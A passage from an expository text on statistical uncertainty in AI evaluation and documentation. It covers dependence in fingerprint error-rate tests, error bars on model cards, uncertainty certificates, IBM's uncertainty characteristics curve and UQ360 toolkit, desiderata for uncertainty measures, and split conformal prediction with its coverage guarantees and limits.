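[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.037 and n = 2,800, the interval runs from 3.1% to 4.5%. That looks reassuringly narrow.

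But the 2,800 comparisons aren't independent. A dry or scarred finger tends to give poor images every time, so it may fail many of its 28 comparisons, and one smudged image appears in seven of them. In the extreme case, all of a finger's comparisons succeed or fail together, and the test contains only 100 independent trials. With n = 100, the interval runs from 1.4% to 9.4%, more than five times as wide as with n = 2,800.

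The truth lies between the two. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two comparisons of the same finger, the effective number of trials is

n_eff = 2,800 / (1 + 27ρ).

With a modest correlation of 0.2, the effective number of trials is about 440 and the interval runs from 2.3% to 5.9%. The supplier could estimate the correlation from its own results, but a buyer who sees only "3.7%" can't. If several of the fingers belonged to the same volunteers, the effective number would be even lower.

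Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, find that researchers have often overlooked both features of this example, dependent test data and low error rates. They compare methods for constructing confidence intervals on synthetic and real data. The intervals' coverage and width vary with sample size, error rate and degree of dependence, so a method that works for one test may fail for another.

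The setting with no false matches has the same problem. Zero false matches in 4,950 independent attempts would put the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 0.06%. But these comparisons are not independent, because each finger appears in 99 of them. The 100 fingers make only 50 pairs that share no finger, and zero false matches in 50 attempts puts the limit at 5.8%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the evaluators chose the setting by finding where false matches disappeared. A bank that wanted to keep impostors out could conclude from this test that false matches are uncommon, but it could not estimate their rate precisely.

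Dependence also affects what the error rate means for employees. A rate of 3.7% is about 104 failures in 2,800 comparisons. If four fingers failed 26 times each, four employees in a hundred are locked out nearly every morning. If 52 fingers failed twice each, about half the staff occasionally have to try again. The supplier warns that people with a history of manual labour will get poorer results, and offers them no redress, which suggests that the first pattern is partly right.

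So even with the interval, the lock manufacturer can conclude only that the average failure rate, among people like the competition's volunteers and on a similar sensor, is probably within a few percentage points of 3.7%. The supplier says a different type of sensor would make performance "extremely poor", and no interval computed from the 2002 images accounts for that.

### Error bars on a model card

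Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card as a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. They were responding to commercial face recognition systems that had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a problem that overall accuracy figures did not show. They therefore ask developers to report results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older men.

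Model cards are also meant to include uncertainty estimates, because splitting the data makes each group smaller. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of 2,000 young women and 10% of 50 older men. The 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 11.4% for the women and from 4.3% to 21.4% for the men. The error rates look equal, but the intervals show that the sample of older men is too small to tell whether the classifier is as accurate for them as for young women.

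The model card has a prompt called "approaches to uncertainty and variability", under which developers explain how they calculated their figures and can give standard deviations or confidence intervals. They should also describe the method, such as averaging five training runs. This description is useful because the method determines which uncertainty the interval covers. Training the same model five times shows how much the result depends on chance in training, while resampling the test cases shows how much it depends on which cases were in the test set.

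One of the two sample cards, for a model that detects smiles, follows the advice and gives 95% intervals. They are calculated by the *bootstrap*, a method that draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and measures how much the error rate varies between samples. The other card, for a model that scores how toxic an online comment is, gives no method for computing an interval. Its test data would need a carefully chosen method, because the testers made the comments by inserting terms such as "gay" or "lesbian" into a set of template sentences. Comments from the same template share most of their words, so, like 28 comparisons of one finger, they are not independent.

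A model card is supposed to include more information about uncertainty than a FactSheet. But when a phone applies the smile detector to a new photograph, the card doesn't indicate whether that particular answer can be trusted.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Bhatt and colleagues argue for reporting uncertainty with each prediction, alongside explanations. They distinguish *procedural transparency*, which covers how developers built a model and includes model cards, from *algorithmic transparency*, which covers how the model behaves. Researchers had mostly pursued algorithmic transparency through explanations. An explanation might show that a diagnosis depended on a patient's age and a shadow on a scan without revealing that the model had seen very few patients of that age, a gap that Bhatt and colleagues want uncertainty estimates to fill.

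Their argument is clearest where different mistakes have different costs. Decision theory recommends the action a that minimises the expected loss,

Σ L(a, y) p(y | x), summed over the possible outcomes y,

where L is the cost of taking action a when the outcome is y, and p(y | x) is the probability of that outcome given what the model knows about the case. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected cost of 100p, and reporting "cancer" has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should report "healthy" only when p is below 1/101, or about 1%. A doctor who receives only the label "no cancer" can't apply this rule, because the label fits a probability of 0.1% as well as one of 30%.

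This rule, like the one for abstaining, fails if the probabilities are wrong. Bhatt and colleagues don't count a miscalibrated estimate as transparency.

Bhatt and colleagues are more tentative about trust. They think the goal is *appropriate* trust, in which people rely on a system more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. But some users may take a published uncertainty figure as a sign that the developers are honest, and trust the system more without understanding the number. Others may take a wide interval as a sign of incompetence. If a tool gave 95% intervals for the stage of a breast cancer, many healthy patients' intervals might include early-stage disease, and doctors could start to overrule the tool every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower interval, covering the middle half of the probability, might work better there. They describe most of this as speculation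 that needs research.

There is firmer evidence that readers misunderstand the figures. In a 2010 survey in Germany and the United States, 20% of participants couldn't pick the biggest risk from 1%, 5% and 10%. Readers misunderstand words too. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but members of the public took it to mean around 60%. A supplier could therefore report a valid bound and still mislead its customers, and none of the proposed forms includes a test for this.

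### What developers write down

Early evidence on how developers used model cards is discouraging. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) turned Google's proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 documents from companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half the documents contained the relevant information. None of the questions mentions uncertainty or intervals, although the proposal called for error bars.

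Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied a much larger collection, the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers had described the training in 74.3% of them, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share with an evaluation section rose to 47%. The reported results tended to be averages over a whole test set. Liang and colleagues didn't count error bars, but a card with no evaluation section is unlikely to contain them, so the share with error bars almost certainly wasn't much above 15% and was probably far lower.

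They also ran an experiment relevant to the theory of lemons. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models left unchanged. Users seem to reward disclosure, as Arnold and colleagues expected.

It is less clear whether they are rewarding quality. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined the 500 most downloaded models for classifying the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The completeness of a model's card correlated quite strongly with its rank by downloads, at 0.62. It is uncertain whether fuller cards lead to more downloads, since developers may take more trouble over models that are already popular. The correlation between completeness and performance on test data was only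 between 0.02 and 0.23, so a complete card was a poor guide to how well a model worked. The theory requires good suppliers to be able to disclose something that bad suppliers can't easily imitate, and a long card is easy for any supplier to write.

About 74% of these models had no information on evaluation, and about 60% had no score. Of the models with a score, around 88% did worse when Kadasi and colleagues tested them. They conclude that the developers overstated their models' performance, but this goes too far, because the new test often used a different dataset from the developer's own. Distribution shift would produce the same result without any exaggeration. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the model cards. Users could not have anticipated a drop of that size from an ordinary confidence interval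 around the developers' scores, because such an interval covers random sampling variation within one kind of text, not the effect of moving to another.

More recently, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 general-purpose models trained on satellite images, which ecologists use for tasks such as mapping forests, in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* They first surveyed 11 conservation scientists and asked them what would matter most for trusting a model's output. Of the ten who answered, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it isn't, and three chose accuracy on benchmarks.

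Developers had not released 26 of the 89 trained models. Of the 63 that outsiders could use, nearly all came with the code and data to repeat the published benchmarks, but none came with a documented way to estimate uncertainty. Young and colleagues applied a strict test: developers had to supply working code that gives an uncertainty value for each prediction or pixel, and mention it in the documentation. Some models might have passed a looser test. Many of these models also produce *embeddings*, numerical descriptions of a place, from which users train a separate classifier, so users would have to estimate part of the uncertainty themselves anyway. Still, the best-supported models did no better than the most obscure, which suggests that lack of money wasn't the main obstacle.

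These reviews mostly cover models that anyone can download, so they are weak evidence about the documents that the largest AI companies publish with their newest systems.

### A certificate that expires

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a stricter document, the *uncertainty certificate*, modelled on the calibration certificate that accompanies a laboratory instrument. It identifies the model, its version and the test sample, and gives the score, the interval and the exact method used to compute the interval, including the random seed. It also carries a digital signature and a date by which somebody must repeat the measurement. The IBM group had wanted FactSheets to work a little like this, as a permanent series of versions in which suppliers could add results but not remove them.

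The score in question combines measures of accuracy, of robustness to disturbed inputs and of how far the predictions depend on particular inputs. Sokolov and colleagues give an example with two automatic checks on an AI agent, one before it acts and one after. In their simulation, the first check scores A = 0.937, the second scores B = 0.862, and the combined score is the product, 0.808. Both scores come from the same 300 test episodes, so an unusually easy set of episodes would raise both. The variance of the product is approximately

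B²σ_A² + A²σ_B² + 2ABρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them, here 0.314. Ignoring the last term gives a 95% interval from 0.773 to 0.843. Including it gives 0.768 to 0.847, so the first interval is 11% too narrow. When Sokolov and colleagues scored two credit models on the same 300 loan applicants, the correlation was 0.712 and the shortfall was 23.6%. The error can also go the other way. In simulations where the interval should have covered the true score 95% of the time, the version that assumed independence covered it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time.

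The system uses the certificate to decide whether to allow an action by comparing the interval with a required score. If the required score is 0.75, the whole interval lies above it and the system allows the action. If the required score is 0.80, it falls inside the interval, and the system refers the action to a higher authority instead of allowing or refusing it. At 0.77, the system would allow the action if the evaluators assumed independence and refer it if they didn't.

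This fixes much of what was wrong with the fingerprint FactSheet. A buyer would know the sample, the method and the date, and the calculation would allow for one kind of dependence. It wouldn't allow for dependence among the test cases, because resampling single cases treats them as independent. To account for that, the fingerprint supplier would have to resample whole fingers.

The expiry date offers rough protection against distribution shift. In the example it falls 90 days after issue, but the calculation does not show that the score will hold for 90 days, or even for ten. Sokolov and colleagues call the result a compliance score but define it as a statistical composite. An operator who requires 0.75 can conclude that the system probably clears 0.75 on cases like those in the test. The certificate has no field for how often a system with that score will do something harmful.

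## IBM's test of prediction intervals

A supplier that attached prediction intervals to its outputs would still have to show that the intervals were good. Coverage alone can't show this, since a hospital could tell every patient to expect a stay of 0 to 365 days and be right almost every time. Navrátil and colleagues at IBM propose a test that considers both coverage and width.

### Misses and width

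Suppose a model has made N predictions on test cases. For case i it predicted ŷᵢ, with a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, and the true value turned out to be yᵢ. The *miss rate* is the share of true values that fall outside their intervals,

ρ = (1/N) × (number of cases in which yᵢ < lᵢ or yᵢ > uᵢ),

and the *bandwidth* is half the average width,

β = (1/2N) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

If every interval is the predicted stay plus or minus 3 days, the bandwidth is 3.

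Both numbers depend on how accurate the predictions are. Hip operations are more predictable than strokes, so a model for hip patients can have narrow intervals even if they are no wider for the patients whose outcomes are less certain. Navrátil and colleagues therefore compare each model with a *constant band*, which keeps the model's predictions but puts the same margin around all of them. The *gain* is the percentage by which the model's own intervals are narrower than the constant band at the same miss rate.

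In their first example, the IBM researchers drew a random curve, took noisy samples from some stretches of it and fitted two models. One was a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs and widens its intervals away from the data. The other used quantile regression, which learns the upper and lower limits directly. They then scaled all the intervals so that the miss rate was 5%.

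| Model | Average width | Width of its constant band | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.4 | 2.2 | 36% |
| Quantile regression | 2.6 | 1.7 | −53% |

A FactSheet could truthfully describe both sets as 95% intervals, but anyone using the quantile regression model would do better to replace its intervals with the same margin around every prediction. The model's predictions were not the problem, because they needed a smaller constant margin than the Gaussian process's did. The comparison somewhat favored the Gaussian process, since the true curve itself came from one.

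A gain of zero needn't be a fault. If the errors are about equally large everywhere, a constant band is the right answer.

### Stretching every interval

A model that wins at a 5% miss rate may lose at 20%. To compare models at every miss rate, Navrátil and colleagues multiply all the margins by one factor k, so that the interval for case i becomes

[ŷᵢ − k(ŷᵢ − lᵢ), ŷᵢ + k(uᵢ − ŷᵢ)].

Doubling k doubles the bandwidth, and the miss rate falls or stays the same. Plotting the miss rate against the bandwidth for every k gives the *uncertainty characteristics curve*, and a lower curve is better. The area under it, A, sums up the curve in one number, from which they calculate an overall gain:

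G = 100% × (A_constant − A_model) / A_constant.

The area is the average bandwidth over all the test cases, where the bandwidth for each case is measured after stretching or shrinking all the intervals by the factor that just captures that case.

The Gaussian process has an overall gain of 57.3%. For quantile regression, the areas of 0.733 and 0.597 imply a gain of about −23%, although the paper reports −31.5%.

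In the second example, the method with the worse intervals got the better result on a standard score. The model was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for its parameters instead of a single set. Its 70 training points lay on either side of a gap between −1 and 1. The researchers tried two approximations to the exact calculation: variational inference, which is fast, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow and which many specialists treat as the gold standard. The bounds from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo widened markedly in the gap, while those from variational inference did not. Yet variational inference had the higher *test likelihood*, a score based on how much probability a model gave to the true values. A developer who chose by that score would have picked variational inference, and users would have had no warning from its bounds that the model lacked training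 data in the gap.

The gain reverses the ranking by likelihood. Over the whole curve, the gain is 6.1% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and −4.3% for variational inference. Over miss rates from 0 to 50%, the figures are 72.7% and −45.3%. This is one artificial problem with a single input, so it shows that likelihood can mislead but not how often.

### Why perfect bounds can gain nothing

The jump from 6.1% to 72.7% points to a weakness in the overall gain. When the margins are symmetric, the area equals the average margin multiplied by the average ratio of error to margin. Suppose a model's predictions are wrong by 1, 1, 4 and 4 days for four patients, and consider three sets of margins:

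| Margins (days) | Area | Bandwidth needed to capture all four |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2.25 | 3 |

Margins of 1, 1, 4 and 4 match the errors exactly, but their gain over the constant band is zero because they are far better at low miss rates and worse at high ones, and the two effects cancel. Margins of 1, 1, 2 and 2 understate the difference between the easy and difficult patients, but their gain is 10%.

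The same thing happened in one of the paper's own tests. Navrátil and colleagues built near-perfect intervals from the true errors and described their curve as the best achievable. The area under that curve was 0.779, compared with 0.645 for ordinary intervals from a well-tuned model.

The remedy is to measure the area only over the miss rates that matter, which the IBM researchers offer as an option. They keep the full range as the default because nobody may know in advance how people will use the model. But a hospital that wants 95% intervals doesn't need a comparison at a 70% miss rate. On road traffic data, two of the researchers' three methods beat the constant band only when the miss rate was below about 20%, and their overall gains were just 4.9% and 3.2%. On Boston house prices, the constant band had the smallest area of all the intervals tested, at 0.250, while the next best had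 0.298.

Stretching all the intervals by one factor also rests on an assumption about the errors, namely that

Y = Ŷ + Ẑε,

where Ŷ is the prediction, Ẑ is the size of a typical error for that case, and ε is a random term with the same distribution for everyone. Errors may be larger for some patients than for others, but they must have the same shape. Navrátil and colleagues consider this mild, since many common distributions fit it or can be transformed to fit. It would fail if routine patients' errors followed a bell curve while patients with rare conditions mostly went home on time and occasionally stayed an extra month. A factor that gave one group 95% coverage would then give the other something else.

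A stay that overran its interval by an hour also adds as much to the miss rate as one that overran by a month. The IBM researchers therefore define a further measure, the *deficit*, the average distance by which true values fall outside their intervals, counting those inside as zero. On the house prices, a deliberately weakened model had only a slightly worse miss rate than the full version but a much worse deficit.

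A method can also make its intervals narrower on average, without missing more often, by giving some randomly chosen cases an interval of zero width and widening the rest. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical treatment after which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice, a doctor, predicts 0 to 4 years for everyone. Bob predicts 0 to 5 years for a random three-quarters of patients and immediate recovery for the rest. Both doctors are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's ranges average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4. On artificial data, the same trick cut the average width from 22.9 to 22.6 while coverage stayed at about 91%.

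The IBM curve would show the problem with Bob's ranges, because stretching a range of zero width leaves it at zero, so his miss rate could never fall below 25%. Min and colleagues propose a more direct check: running a method several times and measuring how much the interval for the same patient changes. They worry that when a method trains a separate model to set the widths, as some do, a researcher could retrain that model until the intervals happened to come out short.

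### A toolkit for developers

IBM released the curve as part of a free software package. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes more than ten methods in the package for estimating uncertainty and divides them into two families. *Intrinsic* methods, such as Gaussian processes, quantile regression and Bayesian neural networks, produce an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. *Extrinsic* methods add one to a model that has none, often by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. This helps a company that has bought a model it can't retrain. Unlike conformal prediction, neither family comes with a general guarantee of coverage.

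Ghosh and colleagues warn that the wrong method can produce poor estimates and mislead users, and that even a highly accurate estimate can mislead if a developer communicates it badly. The documentation for the UQ360 toolkit therefore presents communication as part of development and includes guidance drawn from psychology. Developers can show a plain range, a shaded band or a plot of dots that each stand for an equally likely outcome. Experiments are still needed to determine how people respond to these displays.

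One of the paper's two code samples shows how easily developers can misuse such tools. It tries eight settings of a quantile regression model and keeps the one with the highest coverage. That rule doesn't penalise wide intervals, so it would favour the hospital that predicts 0 to 365 days.

### How accurate is a model on new data?

The toolkit also includes a method that estimates a model's accuracy on a new batch of cases without knowing the true answers, and puts an interval around that estimate. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*. Such an estimate would help a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default, because the lender won't know how many of the predictions were right until the loans have ended.

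IBM's test uses three layers of models. The *base model* classifies a batch of cases. A *performance predictor* estimates the chance that each classification is right, and the average of these chances is the estimated accuracy for the batch, say 85%. An *uncertainty model* estimates how far that figure may be from the batch's actual accuracy.

The uncertainty model has to learn from examples where the performance predictor was wrong, so the researchers created distribution shift. They split a dataset on one feature, such as the interest rate on a loan, then took most of the training data from one side and most of the "new" data from the other. The mixtures ranged from no shift to no overlap. They tested the method on each of 15 datasets after training the uncertainty model on the other 14.

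They scored the intervals with a cost. If δ is the actual error in the estimated accuracy and u is the margin, the cost for one batch is

α × max(δ − u, 0) + (1 − α) × max(u − δ, 0).

With α = 0.9, the penalty for a margin that is too narrow is nine times the penalty for one that is too wide by the same amount. Suppose the estimate is 85% and the true accuracy is 75%, so δ is 10 points. A margin of 6 points has a penalty of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and a margin of 14 points has a penalty of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

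With the most accurate of four performance predictors, and averaging over values of α from 0.5 to 0.95, the results were:

| Method | Cost, same kind of shift as in training | Cost, different kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Standard error, rescaled using simulated shifts | 1.77 | 1.15 |
| Constant margin, set using simulated shifts | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Uncertainty model | 1.33 | 0.97 |

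To create a different kind of shift, the researchers removed between half and 70% of the cases, choosing those most or least similar to a randomly selected one. They consider this kind of shift more realistic. The uncertainty model still had the lowest cost, but much of its improvement over the standard error came from rescaling the margins on examples of shift. The standard error covers only sampling variation, so it shrinks as a batch grows, however unfamiliar the batch is. The uncertainty model's most useful inputs came from classifiers trained to tell the old data from the new. If they can do this easily, the batch is unfamiliar.

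The method offers one answer to the FactSheets question about whether a service can detect that a customer's data differ from its training data. But the experiments covered only *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes while the relation between a case's features and the right answer stays the same. If a recession makes borrowers with good records start to default, this month's applications may look exactly like last year's, and no method that uses only the applications could detect the change. Elder and colleagues also tested only tabular data and two simple kinds of base model. They compared costs rather than coverage, so a lender can't conclude from these results that a 90% interval would hold 90% of the time.

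The interval is a range for the accuracy of a whole batch. A loan officer who read "accuracy between 80% and 90%" as the chance that one applicant's classification was right would be making the mistake Trivedi and Nord call construct drift. In one of their examples from science, chemists who predict molecular properties often train several models and report the models' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but rarely test whether it matches the size of the errors. In another, prediction intervals for battery life may hold on the test data but ignore changes in how people use the battery.

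Trivedi and Nord recommend checking whether theory supports an uncertainty estimate, whether it holds up on data, and whether it fits what experts know about the system. The IBM curve is a check against data, which can show whether one set of intervals did better than another on a particular test set. A good result doesn't establish that the intervals will hold next year or for patients with a rare condition.

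### What a measure of uncertainty should satisfy

Navrátil and colleagues assume that a wider interval means more uncertainty, which is doubtful when the likely outcomes aren't next to each other. Suppose half of a hospital's patients go home after about 2 days and half after about 20, with a standard deviation of one day within each group. The average stay is 11 days and the overall standard deviation is about 9. The range within one standard deviation of the average runs from about 2 to 20 days, but it contains only about 52% of patients, and hardly anyone stays 11 days. Two short ranges, from 1 to 3 days and from 19 to 21 days, contain about 68% of patients and span only 4 days in total.

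Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, propose measuring uncertainty by the total size of such ranges. A *highest density region* is the smallest set of values that contains a stated share of the probability, and it may be in several pieces. They adapt a list of requirements from earlier work on what a measure of uncertainty should satisfy. In outline:

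- Uncertainty is never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the model has no doubt about its parameters.
- Moving probability from more likely to less likely values, without creating a new peak, never reduces uncertainty.
- Spreading out the model's beliefs about its parameters, around the same average, never reduces uncertainty.
- Moving those beliefs elsewhere without changing their spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

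Variance fails the third requirement. If some patients in the 2-day and 20-day groups instead stayed around 11 days, the outcome would be harder to predict, but the variance would fall. *Differential entropy*, another common measure, fails the first requirement. If a stay is equally likely to end at any moment within a half-day window, its entropy is ln 0.5 = −0.69 when time is measured in days and ln 12 = 2.48 when it is measured in hours.

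Goring and colleagues prove that their measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty meet all five requirements. Their measure of total uncertainty violates the fourth, because it can fall when an overconfident model becomes less confident and its predictions move closer to the truth, which they argue is desirable. They also show that the definition of spread, which is based on probability density, follows from distance to a uniform distribution. This addresses the possible objection that the definition was bound to favour a density-based measure. In tests on three artificial problems, one version of their measure identified the reliable predictions better than variance or entropy did. However, the main tests used the true probabilities for every measure, and these are unknown in practical settings such as hospitals.

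Other researchers don't accept every requirement on the list. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a measure of epistemic uncertainty for classifiers that violates the last one. For each possible answer, it divides the variance of the model's probability by twice the average probability. A variance of 0.01 therefore contributes 0.01 for an answer with an average probability of 50%, but 0.1 for one with an average of 5%. A doctor worried about a rare but deadly disease might want this extra weight on unlikely answers.

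Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that such lists start in the wrong place. In their view, a developer should first choose a loss function, and the measures of uncertainty then follow from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) takes a similar route for numerical predictions. With squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, Alamri and colleagues' decomposition is

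expected loss = (m̄ − p)² + Var(m) + average of m(1 − m),

where m is the probability given by each plausible model, m̄ is the average of these probabilities and p is the true probability. The variance is the epistemic part and the last term is the aleatoric part.

Suppose two models put a patient's risk at 20% and 80%. The epistemic part of the variance is 0.09 and the aleatoric part is 0.16. If the hospital treats their average as a single model that gives a risk of 50%, the epistemic part falls to zero and the aleatoric part rises to 0.25. The patient and the calculations are the same, so a report that separates the two kinds of uncertainty also has to state which model the hospital is using.

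The remaining term, (m̄ − p)², measures how far the average forecast is from the truth. If both models put the risk at 20% when it is actually 90%, the epistemic part is zero and this term is 0.49. The hospital can't detect that error from the models alone. It has to follow up its patients and compare the forecasts with what happened to them, as it would to compute a miss rate.

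## Conformal prediction, a guarantee with a proof

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set the width of future intervals. The intervals provably reach their stated coverage on average, however poor the model is, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. Most applications now use *split conformal prediction*, a simpler version from 2002 that requires training only one model.

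### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a bus company wants a 90% prediction interval for the length of each journey, so it accepts a miss rate α of 0.1. It proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model f on one set of past journeys, so that f(x) is the predicted length of a journey with features x, such as the route and the time of day.
2. Take n other past journeys, the *calibration set*, and compute the model's error on each, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
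3. Sort these errors and let q be the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new journey, report f(x) ± q.

With n = 19, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7 minutes and the model predicts a journey of 40 minutes, the interval runs from 33 to 47 minutes.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new journey is ranked along with the n calibration journeys. For 90% coverage with 20 calibration journeys, it gives the 19th smallest error, which has coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th, which has coverage of only 18/21, or 86%. When k is larger than n, no calibration error is big enough, so the interval has to be infinite. For 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine calibration journeys.

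The proof is short. This is close to the version given by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*:

1. The company fitted the model without using the calibration journeys or the new one. If those n + 1 journeys are exchangeable, so are the model's errors on them.
2. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ties aside).
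3. The new error is no larger than q exactly when its rank among all n + 1 errors is at most k.
4. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).
5. An error no larger than q means that the true length lies inside f(x) ± q.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is or what distribution the journeys follow. A bad model makes large errors, so q is large and the intervals are wide. Without ties, coverage also can't exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1).

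The basic version puts the same margin around every prediction, so it is the constant band from IBM's test with a rule for choosing its width. The same rule works for other measures of error. If the model also estimates the typical error σ(x) for each journey, the company can rank the ratios Sᵢ/σ(Xᵢ) and report f(x) ± qσ(x). Navrátil and colleagues stretched a model's own intervals by a factor, and the company would use this rule to choose that factor. For a classifier, a common measure is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If q is 0.85, the reported set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

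The developer has to choose the model and the measure before looking at the calibration errors. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that a developer can lose the guarantee just by comparing two models on the calibration set and keeping the better one.

### What a buyer of one system gets

The 90% is an average over imaginary repetitions in which the company draws a new calibration set, computes a new margin and makes one prediction. A real company calibrates once and then uses the same margin for months. If its 19 journeys happened to be smooth, q is too small for that whole period. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes coverage as varying from one calibration set to the next but fixed once calibration is complete.

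The ranks also determine how much coverage varies. Replace each calibration error with its percentile among all the errors the model would make on future journeys. If journeys are independent draws from one distribution, these percentiles behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, and the percentile of q is the coverage that the company will get. The kth smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, so

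coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, coverage averages exactly 1 − α, with a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 19 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of √(0.09/21), or about 6.5 percentage points.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibrations | Chance of coverage below 85% |
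|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% | 20% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | less than 1 in 10,000 |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration gives coverage well below that mean. All customers of a supplier get the same margin, so they share a single draw from the distribution. A supplier who calibrated on 19 cases can truthfully advertise 90% coverage, even though there is a one in five chance that the product covers less than 85% of cases.

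In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found the same spread in practice. They trained a model on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine types, then calibrated it many times on small separate sets. With ten images per set, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. The shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200 images. They worry that clinicians read "valid for any sample size" and conclude that the sample size doesn't matter.

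They also argue that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. That seems too pessimistic, because Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a supplier can simply run the method at a stricter level. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that this particular system covers at least 90% of cases. With 29 calibration cases, the supplier can use the largest error, because the chance that all 29 errors fall below the 90th percentile is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. This makes the intervals wider, so they cover nearly 97% of cases on average. With 999 cases, the supplier would use roughly the 915th smallest error instead of the 900th, which widens the intervals much less.

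This fix depends on splitting the data. *Full conformal prediction* avoids setting data aside by refitting the model for every possible answer, which takes far more computation. It has the same average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme example in which about 10% of training sets produce intervals that never contain the truth, even though average coverage is still 90%. Ordinary measures of error will often perform much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

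Buyers can check a system's coverage on their own cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of coverage in a batch of future cases, which reflects chance variation in both the calibration cases and the batch. Over 100 new cases, the standard deviation of coverage is 7.2 points if the supplier calibrated on 19 cases and 3.1 points if it used 999. If a buyer finds the truth inside 84 of 100 intervals, the result is within ordinary chance variation for 19 calibration cases, but for 999 it is a reason to suspect that the buyer's cases differ from the supplier's. The buyer can also calculate a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 90% for the coverage on cases like its own, without relying on the supplier's assumptions.

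### Why nobody can promise it for each person

The proof treats the new journey as random too, so the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over journeys. The intervals could therefore fail on every journey in heavy snow if such journeys are rare.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can repair this for every individual without further assumptions. Their result applies when the inputs vary continuously, so that no two journeys are exactly alike. Any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must then produce intervals of infinite expected length. The idea of the proof is to hide an exception where no dataset would reveal it:

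1. Pick any journey description x and an absurd length, such as 10,000 minutes.
2. Imagine a second world that is the same as the real one, except that one journey in a million has exactly the description x and lasts exactly 10,000 minutes. In that world, every journey with description x takes 10,000 minutes, so the method must include 10,000 in the interval for x at least 90% of the time.
3. A sample of 1,000 journeys from the second world contains no such exception 99.9% of the time, and then nobody could tell it from a sample of the real world. In the real world, the method must therefore include 10,000 minutes at least 89.9% of the time.
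4. Making the exception ever rarer raises this figure to 90%, and the same argument works for any other length.

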